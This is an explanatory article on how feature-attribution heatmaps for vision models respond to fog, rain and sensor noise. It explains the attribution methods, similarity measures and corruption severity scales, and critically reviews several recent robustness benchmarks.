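# How feature-attribution heatmaps for vision models change under rain, fog and sensor noise

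## What does a heatmap claim, and what do rain, fog and noise do to an image?

A feature-attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one number that a trained vision model computes from that image. A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the image. Engineers use heatmaps to check whether an image classifier, an object detector or a driving system relies on sensible parts of the image. Most of the common methods date from the 2010s, and their inventors demonstrated them mainly on clean photographs. Outdoor cameras also produce images degraded by rain, fog and electronic noise. Researchers call such degradation "corruption" when nobody designed it to fool the model, and it can change heatmaps considerably.

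Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb thirty metres ahead of a car. In clear air, the car's detector draws a box around her, and the heatmap for that detection is bright on her coat and legs. When fog comes in, the detector still draws the box, with a somewhat lower score, but the bright patch now lies on the road in front of her. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image classifiers, shows similar changes with real images. It compares class activation maps, an early type of heatmap, for clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs. In the clean versions, the maps concentrate on the regions that identify the class, but in the corrupted ones they shift or fragment.

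Three different events can produce that second heatmap, and it would look the same in each case. The model may now detect the pedestrian partly from the road. It may still rely only on the pedestrian, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Or the prediction may have changed, with the box moving down or the top class becoming "cyclist", and the heatmap correctly explains the new output. An engineer would want to retrain the model in the first case and drop the attribution method in the second. In the third, they would want to check the detector's errors before looking at any heatmap.

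### The target score

Each heatmap is computed for a single output of the model, called the target score. For a classifier this is usually a logit, the raw number for one class before softmax converts the numbers for all classes into probabilities that add up to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, defines attribution on the logit. This choice matters in fog because the probability of "pedestrian" can fall when the pedestrian logit falls or when the "pole" logit rises, and a heatmap of the probability mixes the two effects.

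The target score need not come from a classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied their method to words in an image caption and to answers to questions about a picture, and noted that any differentiable output will do. For a detector, the natural choice is the score of one candidate box, and for a driving system it might be one coordinate of the planned path. A comparison between a clean and a corrupted image has to use the same target for both. If fog changes the top class from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", software that always explains the top class will produce heatmaps for two different targets, and the difference between them will look like an effect of the fog on the explanation. Restricting the comparison to prediction-preserving pairs, in which the model gives the same prediction for both versions of the image, removes most of this problem, though the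 score behind an unchanged label can still have dropped by half.

### How the main methods compute a heatmap

Write f(x) for the target score of image x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The oldest recipe takes the gradient

∂f/∂xᵢ

or its absolute value. This is the rate at which the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel at once. The weakness is saturation. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature whose complete removal would change the score a lot. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

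xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Sarpong and Commey point out that these products add up to the difference between the image's score and a black image's score only if the model is linear, which deep networks are not.

Integrated Gradients repairs the sum. The method needs a baseline b, a reference image that stands for "nothing there" and is often plain black. It fades the real image in from the baseline along a straight line, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

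IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If the detector gives the photograph a logit of 9 and the black image a logit of 1, the pixel scores sum to 8.

The drawback is that every score depends on the baseline. A pixel equal to its baseline value gets a score of zero however the model uses it, so a black coat contributes nothing to an Integrated Gradients heatmap with a black baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two pixels, f = x₁·x₂, where both equal 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each pixel receives one half, but with the baseline (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are valid, because the second covers only the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), in which the first pixel stays the same.

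Grad-CAM works on a coarser level. A convolutional network, the kind of vision model that passes small filters across the image, ends in a stack of feature maps: small grids, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the target score with respect to every cell of feature map Fₖ and average it over the Z cells of the grid, which gives one weight per map. They then add up the maps in proportion to their weights and set negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

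wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Fₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σ wₖ · Fₖ(i, j) ), summed over all maps k

The resulting map is small, 14 by 14 cells for the two older networks they used, VGG and AlexNet, and interpolation stretches it to the size of the photograph. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may fill one or two of them. The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class, so a patch of road that lowers the pedestrian score does not appear on the map. The averaging step can also produce a map that does not match what the prediction rests on. This is a known failure, and according to Sarpong and Commey, a later variant named HiResCAM drops the averaging to avoid it.

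The remaining family needs no gradients. It hides parts of the image and records what happens to the score. Occlusion slides a patch p across the image and assigns it the loss:

scoreₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and then switches many random subsets of them off. Let z be the list of which superpixels stay on, x(z) the resulting image, and π(z) a weight that favours images close to the original. LIME looks for the simple linear model g that minimises

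Σ π(z) · (f(x(z)) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω penalises complicated answers. The coefficients of g are the heatmap. SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the d patches, S is any group of patches without patch i, and v(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)], summed over all groups S

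Patch i's Shapley value is the average gain from revealing it, over all orders of revealing the patches. With d patches there are 2ᵈ groups, so exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty patches. KernelSHAP, the common version for images, instead samples some of the groups and solves a weighted regression whose solution is the Shapley values. For all of these methods, the user must choose how to hide a patch. Grey squares, blur and invented background give different heatmaps, and all three can create images unlike anything in the training data.

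With so many free choices, it is normal for heatmaps of the same prediction to disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a heatmap means something only relative to the assumptions of its method. Studies of corrupted images must therefore use the same method, baseline and way of hiding regions for the clean image and the foggy one.

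### Fog, rain and noise as operations on pixels

Fog has a compact physical model. Light from an object thins out on its way to the camera, and daylight scattered by the droplets fills the gap:

x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·A, with t = exp(−β·distance)

Here x is the pixel in clear air, x′ the same pixel in fog, A the colour of the scattered light, t the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β the density of the fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this model to add fog to clear street photographs. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility under a kilometre, so β is at least about 0.003 per metre. *SynFog* (2024), a dataset of simulated fog, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which give visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

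In the densest of these settings, t is 0.55 for the pedestrian at 30 metres. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, her coat is at 0.1, her face is at 0.6, and the scattered light is at 0.8. The fog raises the coat to 0.42 and the face to 0.69, which reduces the contrast between them from 0.5 to 0.27. The road surface 10 metres from the camera keeps 82 per cent of its contrast, while a house front at 100 metres keeps about 14 per cent, so the fog fades distant parts of the street scene more than near ones.

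The fog model treats the fog as uniform and the scattered light as the same everywhere, though Sakaridis and colleagues accept the latter as generally valid only by day. It also needs the distance to the scene at every pixel. Distances computed from a pair of cameras contain holes and errors, and *SynFog* warns that these leave visible gaps and jumps in the synthetic fog. Such artefacts add new edges to the image, which a vision model can respond to.

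Much of the research on robustness uses a quite different fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying fifteen types of corruption to ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Its fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, and is laid over the picture without accounting for distance. A pedestrian at thirty metres can therefore get the same amount of fog as the road at ten.

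Rain affects an image in several ways, so no single equation describes it. Falling drops smear into thin bright streaks during the exposure, and simulations often add these streaks to the image as an extra layer. Drops on the lens or windscreen strongly distort and blur the scene behind them, but only in a few places. More distant rain merges into a veil that lowers contrast much as thin fog does. The fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C include snow, frost and fog but no rain, so a "weather" result on that benchmark may not cover rain.

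Sensor noise is a random error in each pixel:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

In the simplest version, the errors εᵢ follow a Gaussian bell curve, which Hendrycks and Dietterich connect to low light. They also include shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles, and impulse noise, in which bit errors give scattered pixels the wrong colour. None of these depends on distance. Noise doesn't move the pedestrian's outline, but it roughens the whole image, including her coat and the road.

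### Severity levels and real weather

Severity is the strength of a corruption. It can be a physical parameter, such as β, or a level on a scale, and ImageNet-C established the convention of five levels for each corruption type. The same level can mean different amounts of damage for different types. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to 5,000 photographs and measured how much each level changed the images. Two of its measures appear below. PSNR, in decibels, reflects the error per pixel and falls as damage increases. LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different two pictures look, so it rises with damage.

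| Corruption | PSNR at levels 1 to 5 | LPIPS at levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 19.0, 15.8, 13.1, 10.6 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.51, 0.60, 0.66 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.9, 12.3, 12.2, 11.8 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.34, 0.40 |
| Frost | 12.4, 10.6, 9.7, 10.3, 9.8 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.39, 0.40, 0.43 |

The PSNR values for noise correspond to a typical pixel error of roughly 8 per cent of the brightness range at level 1 and 29 per cent at level 5. For fog, the error is about 20 per cent at level 1 and 26 per cent at level 5. By this measure, fog at level 1 is already worse than noise at level 3, but by LPIPS, fog at level 5 is milder than noise at level 2. Frost causes less pixel error at level 4 than at level 3. Readers can therefore learn little from a finding that a heatmap "holds up to severity 3" unless they know which corruption and which software were used. The software matters because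 Becker and colleagues also found that two programs apply "Gaussian blur" at different strengths for the same level.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, leaves out level 5, the top of the scale, because the corruption often hides the target object. When the object can't be seen, failing to highlight it is hardly a fault in the heatmap.

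In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene, do well in real weather if they do well on synthetic corruptions. They took models trained on clear images and scored them on synthetic corruptions at level 3 and on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation between the two scores was 0.759 for the average over all synthetic corruptions and 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues read the averages as support for synthetic testing, which is fair for ranking models overall, but synthetic fog is a weak guide to performance in real fog. The study measured accuracy rather than heatmaps,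 and a corruption that lowers accuracy realistically might still change heatmaps unrealistically.

Robustness results from synthetic weather may not carry over to real weather, even when the images look similar. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, tuned its synthetic rain until two appearance statistics fell within the range of real rainy photographs, but it states that this checks only appearance, not whether robustness results carry over.

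Photographs taken in real weather have the right optics, but they often differ from the clear-weather photographs in more than the weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset and tested them on ACDC, where performance fell by as much as 62.9 per cent at night. They attribute the loss to the environment alone, but the test photographs come from different streets and different cameras, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with weather or darkness. These differences are an even bigger problem for comparing heatmaps. Synthetic fog leaves a pedestrian on the same pixels, so the clear and foggy heatmaps can be laid over each other. With real fog, even if the dataset includes a clear-weather photograph of the same spot, the pedestrian will have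 moved and the heatmaps will not line up.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

People who call a heatmap "good" may mean any of three properties, and corruption pulls them apart.

Stability is the similarity between the heatmaps of a clean image and its corrupted version. If the bright patch stays on the pedestrian's coat after noise is added, the heatmap is stable for that pair. The next section covers how to measure this similarity. Lipschitz stability is a strict mathematical form of the idea, which requires that the change in the heatmap never exceed a fixed multiple of the change in the image. Raw gradients fail this requirement in practice, according to Sarpong and Commey. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable, but its heatmaps would be worthless because they wouldn't depend on the model.

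Faithfulness is how well a heatmap matches what the model's output depends on. For example, a heatmap that is bright on the road is unfaithful if covering the road doesn't change the pedestrian score, but replacing the pedestrian with plain background (a removal test) makes the score drop sharply.

Plausibility is how well the heatmap matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap that shows a bright, well-shaped pedestrian is plausible. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that produces crisp outlines of objects, is the standard example of why plausibility can mislead. Sarpong and Commey cite the finding by Adebayo and others that its maps look much the same after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Such a map can look plausible and still contain almost no information about the model.

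In the fog scene, then, the heatmap on the road is unstable and implausible whatever the detector is doing. Its faithfulness depends on whether the detector is using the road. If the detector has begun to do so, a faithful heatmap has to move, and a method valued for its stability would hide the change. A shift in the heatmap can therefore come from a defect in the method or from a change in the model's behavior.

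### Heatmaps and object outlines on clean images

Heatmaps do not neatly cover the object even on clean images, so heat on the road in a foggy image is not necessarily a symptom of the fog. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper by Somani and Prasad, ran nine attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier and compared the thresholded heatmaps with object outlines. It measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that heatmap and object share divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM reached 0.70, Integrated Gradients 0.55, LIME 0.46, occlusion 0.44 and KernelSHAP 0.40. On underwater scenes, also without added corruption, Grad-CAM fell to 0.55 and KernelSHAP to 0.29.

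Somani and Prasad also used SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to draw reference outlines, and split the error into two measures. Coverage is the part of the object that the heatmap reaches, and spill is the part of the heatmap that lies outside the object. On Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 per cent of the object on average, while spill for LIME and SHAP was often 30 per cent or more. The coverage figure is hard to reconcile with the IoU of 0.70, because IoU can't exceed coverage when both use the same outline and threshold. The outlines came from different sources and the thresholds may have differed too, so the figures are best treated as rough, and they come from a single network. It is still fairly clear that the heatmaps miss parts of the object and mark areas outside it, which is consistent with classifiers learning whatever separates one class from another. A heatmap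 that marks only a bird's belly can be entirely faithful if the classifier uses the belly, and so can one that marks the foliage if the classifier has learned that a certain species sits in a certain kind of bush.

The methods also produced different heatmaps for the same clean photograph. On Pascal VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, so switching methods can shift the highlighted area more than moderate fog might.

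A heatmap in fog should therefore be compared with the heatmap of the same scene without fog, using the same method and target score. One convenient measure is the object share, the fraction of a heatmap's total absolute score that falls inside one object's outline. If a pedestrian's object share in fog is 0.35, its distance from an ideal of 1 doesn't show that the detector has stopped using her. If her share in the clean image was 0.38, fog has barely changed it, and the low value comes from the method, her size in the frame, or what the detector was already using. If it was 0.80, her share has fallen by more than half, and it is worth testing whether the detector also relies on her less.

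## How much do heatmaps change as corruption increases?

How much a heatmap changes depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose the heatmap for the pedestrian at the kerb is 224 pixels square, with one bright patch of 16 by 16 pixels on her coat and small scores everywhere else. In fog, that patch swaps scores with an equally sized patch of road, and no other pixel changes. The structural similarity of the two heatmaps, a common measure, is 0.97, where 1 means identical. Their Spearman rank correlation is 0.985, but they share none of their 100 brightest pixels.

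### Measures of similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two heatmaps window by window, often over 11 by 11 pixels. For each window,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean scores of the two heatmaps in that window, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM is the average over all windows. In the example, only about 1,350 of the 50,176 windows touch the old or the new patch, and the heatmaps are identical in all the others, so losing all the heat on the pedestrian lowers SSIM by less than 0.03. Software usually rescales both heatmaps to the range 0 to 1 before computing SSIM. A single extreme pixel, which noise can easily produce, then compresses all the other scores and lowers SSIM even if the rest of the pattern is intact.

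Spearman rank correlation replaces every score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Every pixel counts equally, and the pedestrian's patch makes up only half a per cent of them, so its fall from the top of the ranking to the middle barely changes the correlation. But noise that reshuffles thousands of unimportant background pixels lowers it a lot.

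The top-k overlap leaves out the background. It takes the k highest-scoring pixels of each heatmap and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. With k = 100, an overlap of 0.06 means that the two sets share about 11 pixels. This measure is harsh because a slight shift of the brightest pixels across a pedestrian's coat can drop the overlap to zero, even though the heatmap still marks the pedestrian.

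Rank-biased overlap (RBO) works on segments instead of pixels. Software cuts the image into patches of similar colour, averages the heat in each, and ranks the patches from hottest to coolest. If A_d is the fraction of the top d segments that the two rankings share, then

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls towards the bottom of the list. The usual choice of 0.9 gives the top ten depths 65 per cent of the weight. If the pedestrian is the hottest segment and fog swaps her with the road, the second hottest, then A₁ is 0 and every other A_d is 1, so in a long list RBO is still 0.9. Even if she trades places with a patch of road ranked sixtieth of 120, RBO only falls to about 0.74.

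Object share is the most direct way to answer the question about the pedestrian, because it measures how much of the heat falls inside her outline. In the example, it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. It misses changes within the outline, such as heat moving from her head to her feet, and its floor depends on the object's size. If noise scatters the heat evenly over the image, object share is 0.02 for a pedestrian who covers 2 per cent of the frame but 0.60 for a lorry that covers 60 per cent. Object share also requires an outline for every object, which may be why none of the studies below reports it.

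None of these five measures reflects the overall strength of a heatmap. If every attribution score drops by two thirds because the pedestrian logit has fallen from 9 to 3, all five still give a perfect match. Stability results should therefore include the target score.

### Pairs with an unchanged prediction

When noise changes a model's top class from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", the heatmap should change too, and counting that change as instability would blame the attribution method for the model's error. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore discards every pair of images in which the top class changes and reports the fraction kept, called retention. According to the paper, most earlier benchmarks did not filter pairs this way, and Quantus, a widely used toolkit, assumes stable predictions without checking for them. Even in the pairs that remain,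 the model may reach the same class from different evidence, so a changed heatmap is not necessarily wrong.

The filter ignores any drop in the model's confidence as long as the top class stays the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a stricter alternative, but they do not test its effect.

Including only photographs whose classification stays the same is a bigger problem at high severity, because more photographs are excluded. Suppose a test uses 100 photographs, 50 easy and 50 hard. In light noise, the model classifies all of them as before, and heatmap similarity is 0.9 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hard ones, so the mean is 0.7. In heavy noise, similarity for the easy ones falls to 0.8, and the hard ones are excluded because the model classifies them all differently. The mean rises to 0.8, which makes the heatmaps look more stable even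 though none became more stable. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the photographs that keep their classification at every level, and by reporting the share retained at each level.

In fog, the filter removes pairs that include those where the detector no longer finds a pedestrian, and these cases matter most for safety. Engineers can still compute a heatmap for the original target, such as the pedestrian score at the pedestrian's location, but they should report these cases separately.

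### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Their photographs, about 70,000 in total, came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10 (images 32 pixels wide).

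Each photograph went through five changes, at one strength each: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening by a factor of 1.5, JPEG compression at quality 40, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The noise has a PSNR of about 16.5 decibels, which places it between levels 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. The combined score is the plain average of SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-100 overlap. These are the results for ImageNet, averaged over networks and changes:

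| Method | SSIM | Spearman | Top-100 overlap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM also came first on CIFAR-10 (0.72) and COCO (0.67). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale the Spearman correlation so that 0.5 means no relation, and the Spearman column converts their published figures back to the usual scale of -1 to 1. They describe the rank order as largely preserved for Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.60 on their scale, but this is only 0.21 on the usual scale, a weak correlation.

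The overlap figures also need care, because part of LIME's poor result comes from how the benchmark compares heatmaps. The benchmark gives every heatmap three colour channels and picks the top 100 of all 150,528 entries. Grad-CAM and LIME have only one score per position, so their entries presumably come in threes and the top 100 cover only about 33 positions. LIME also assigns the same score to a whole superpixel of about 500 pixels, so the choice of the top 100 within it is arbitrary, and the superpixels change when LIME segments the noisy image again.

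Of the three datasets, only ImageNet has a meaningful target score. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their ImageNet outputs, so they sorted enlarged pictures of ten kinds of object into 1,000 classes that were unrelated or too fine. Slight noise can switch the prediction from one dog breed to another, which counts as a change. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the final layer with a new one of 80 outputs but fine-tuned none of the networks, so the new layer apparently has random weights and its classes mean nothing. With this layer, ResNet-50 kept its prediction for 88 per cent of rotated COCO images, compared with 59 per cent for the trained layer on ImageNet, which would be odd if the new layer recognised objects.

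The retention figures in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* are inconsistent. The main paper reports that a mean of 63.3 per cent of ImageNet pairs were retained across all networks and changes, but the supplement reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent were retained after the shift, the brightening or the compression. The average over all five changes is therefore about 25 per cent, and 63.3 per cent is the average for rotation and noise alone. The main paper also states that the smallest group of retained pairs had 553 members, but 0.1 per cent of its 40,000 ImageNet photographs is 40.

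The near-zero values are hard to believe. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left by the shift confuses the networks. But the strip covers only 9 per cent of the image, and most ImageNet predictions stay the same after the rotation, which leaves black corners covering 10 per cent. A software fault seems more likely than a real effect. The paper's warning that up to 99 per cent of unfiltered pairs involve a changed prediction depends on these conditions.

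Rotation also has a drawback, because even a heatmap that followed the object perfectly would score lower. The benchmark compares the rotated image's heatmap with the original heatmap, and the paper describes no step that rotates it back. A point 80 pixels from the centre therefore moves by 21 pixels. This lowers the score more for Integrated Gradients, which assigns a value to each pixel, than for Grad-CAM, whose cells in this benchmark are mostly 32 pixels wide.

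Gaussian noise has neither problem, and most ImageNet predictions survive it. The supplement lists its results separately. Averaged over the four networks, the combined scores are:

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Pairs kept | 71% | 76% | 20% |

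Grad-CAM still scores highest after all these corrections, but its lead is much smaller for the vision transformer, where the ImageNet scores under noise are 0.82 for Grad-CAM and 0.77 for Integrated Gradients. The ranking of the lower-scoring methods is less certain than the main paper claims. For example, with JPEG compression on COCO, ResNet-50 kept 12 per cent of its predictions, and LIME (0.51) scored higher than Integrated Gradients (0.41).

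### Noise and class activation maps

In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with five related methods. All six build a coarse heatmap from a network's feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, Grad-CAM++ takes a weighted average, and HiResCAM doesn't average them. XGradCAM uses another weighting, AblationCAM switches off each feature map and measures how much the score drops, and EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class. They tested the methods on 1,000 images from each of five datasets (ImageNet, Caltech-101, two sets of pet photographs and one of skin lesions), using ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer.

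Their robustness score is a product:

robustness = consistency × responsiveness

Consistency is the median RBO over pairs with an unchanged class. Responsiveness is the extent to which RBO reveals that the class has changed. More precisely, it is the probability that a pair with a changed class has a lower RBO than a pair with an unchanged one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The idea is sensible, since a heatmap ought to stay put when the prediction does and to move when the prediction changes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the published scores are:

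| Method | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.421 | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.418 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 | 0.346 | 0.339 | 0.336 | 0.343 |
| XGradCAM | 0.236 | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| EigenCAM | 0.215 | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.212 |

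Shot noise and speckle (noise that grows with brightness) gave similar results. For any one method, the type of noise changes the score by about 0.02 at most, which is within the stated variation. The choice of method changes the score far more, and the order of the methods is nearly the same for the other networks and datasets.

The product is flawed, however, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would beat Grad-CAM++. Its heatmap would never change, so it would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, for a score of 0.5. The best score in the main results for the four networks is 0.481.

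Sarkar and colleagues also tested low, medium and high severity, which for Gaussian noise meant variances of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01. Even the highest, with a PSNR of 20 decibels, is milder than level 2 of ImageNet-C and less than half the variance that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used. From low to medium, Grad-CAM's score falls from 0.390 to 0.374 and EigenCAM's from 0.650 to 0.215. Sarkar and colleagues explain that EigenCAM hardly responds to changes in the predicted class, but low noise rarely causes such changes, so this weakness rarely lowers its score at that level.

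More strangely, the scores for medium and high corruption are identical for every method and corruption type. The paper also reports shot noise results at three levels, although it gives shot noise no adjustable strength. At the low level, the motion blur is one pixel long and the Gaussian blur is a tenth of a pixel wide, which barely changes the photograph. The heatmap and predictions should therefore stay the same, leaving no responsiveness to compute. Yet the paper reports responsiveness scores of 0.384 and 0.388 for Grad-CAM.

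Other results also repeat. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has exactly the same 48 scores as the standard one, although they are different networks. When Sarkar and colleagues switched to another segmentation algorithm, all 48 scores fell by exactly 0.001. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce such patterns. Whatever the cause, the scores are weak evidence until somebody reproduces them, and they can't establish how heatmaps change as corruption becomes more severe.

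### Medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues trained eight networks on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They compared eight attribution methods on the four convolutional networks and two other methods on the four transformers. They measured the similarity of heatmaps with SSIM, Euclidean distance (lower is better) and a measure of their own called convolution density agreement. To compute it, they average each heatmap over 3 by 3 pixels, rescale it to sum to 1, and subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two heatmaps, a standard distance between distributions, from 1. The averaging makes small shifts in position lower the score less. Two heatmaps that spread their heat thinly over the whole image can also score well, even if their details are unrelated.

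The natural corruptions were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, and they had no separate severity levels. This table gives agreement, SSIM and distance, in that order, for ResNet-50 on images of skin lesions. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

| Method | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.94, 0.95, 9.3 | 0.83, 0.78, 25.9 | 0.83, 0.78, 25.3 |
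| Grad-CAM | 0.90, 0.92, 11.7 | 0.74, 0.71, 32.7 | 0.71, 0.68, 34.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77, 0.62, 9.5 | 0.77, 0.61, 9.6 | 0.75, 0.61, 9.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74, 0.52, 12.8 | 0.61, 0.22, 17.4 | 0.61, 0.23, 17.7 |

The contrast result is the most relevant to fog, which reduces the contrast of an object at a fixed distance in nearly the same way. Unlike real fog, though, this corruption doesn't vary with distance. When contrast dropped, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, but SSIM for Integrated Gradients was just 0.52. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps barely changed.

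Repetto and colleagues don't report limiting these tests to images whose predictions stayed the same. This hardly matters for contrast, but it matters more for JPEG compression and speckle noise, which cut ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions to 0.77 and 0.73 respectively. On chest X-rays, speckle noise cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64, so at least 30 per cent of the predictions must have changed. The paper's conclusion that natural noise alters heatmaps "despite unchanged predictions" is well supported for contrast, but much less so for JPEG compression and speckle noise.

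SmoothGrad's figures are almost the same for all three corruptions, even though lower contrast affected the network much less than the other two. This may be because SmoothGrad adds different random noise on each run, so even two runs on the same clean image give slightly different heatmaps. That difference may account for most of the distance in the table. LIME also samples at random and has the same problem. Any stability test of a random method should include a second run on the clean image, to measure how much of the change comes from the method alone.

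### Severity and weather

Only one of these groups measured heatmap change as a full curve over severity. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), Tětková and Hansen changed the brightness, hue and saturation of ImageNet photographs in small steps, and also rotated, scaled and shifted them. They extended each range until the probability of the correct class had fallen by about 10 per cent on average. At each step they correlated the new heatmap with the original. When the image had been rotated, scaled or shifted, they first applied the same change to the original heatmap.

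The score divides the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve, so 1 means the heatmap is as stable as the prediction. On 391 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 for brightness and 0.21 for rotation, while raw gradients scored 0.47 for brightness and 0.13 for rotation. For these methods, the correlation dropped steeply at small rotations, but the probability hardly moved. A test at one strength can therefore miss most of the change. If the heatmap has already changed greatly at that strength, doubling the strength may seem to have little effect.

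Two methods did far better. The best version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs, reached 0.92 for brightness and 0.80 for rotation. Guided backpropagation reached 1.01 and 0.82, mainly because its heatmaps largely reproduce the image. It did badly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out its highest-scoring pixels to test whether the prediction depended on them.

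The brightness curves give another reason to doubt the retention figures of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. Tětková and Hansen changed brightness by up to 95 levels out of 255, and the probability fell only modestly. Multiplying brightness by 1.5 adds only 64 levels to a mid-grey pixel, so it should not change nearly every prediction.

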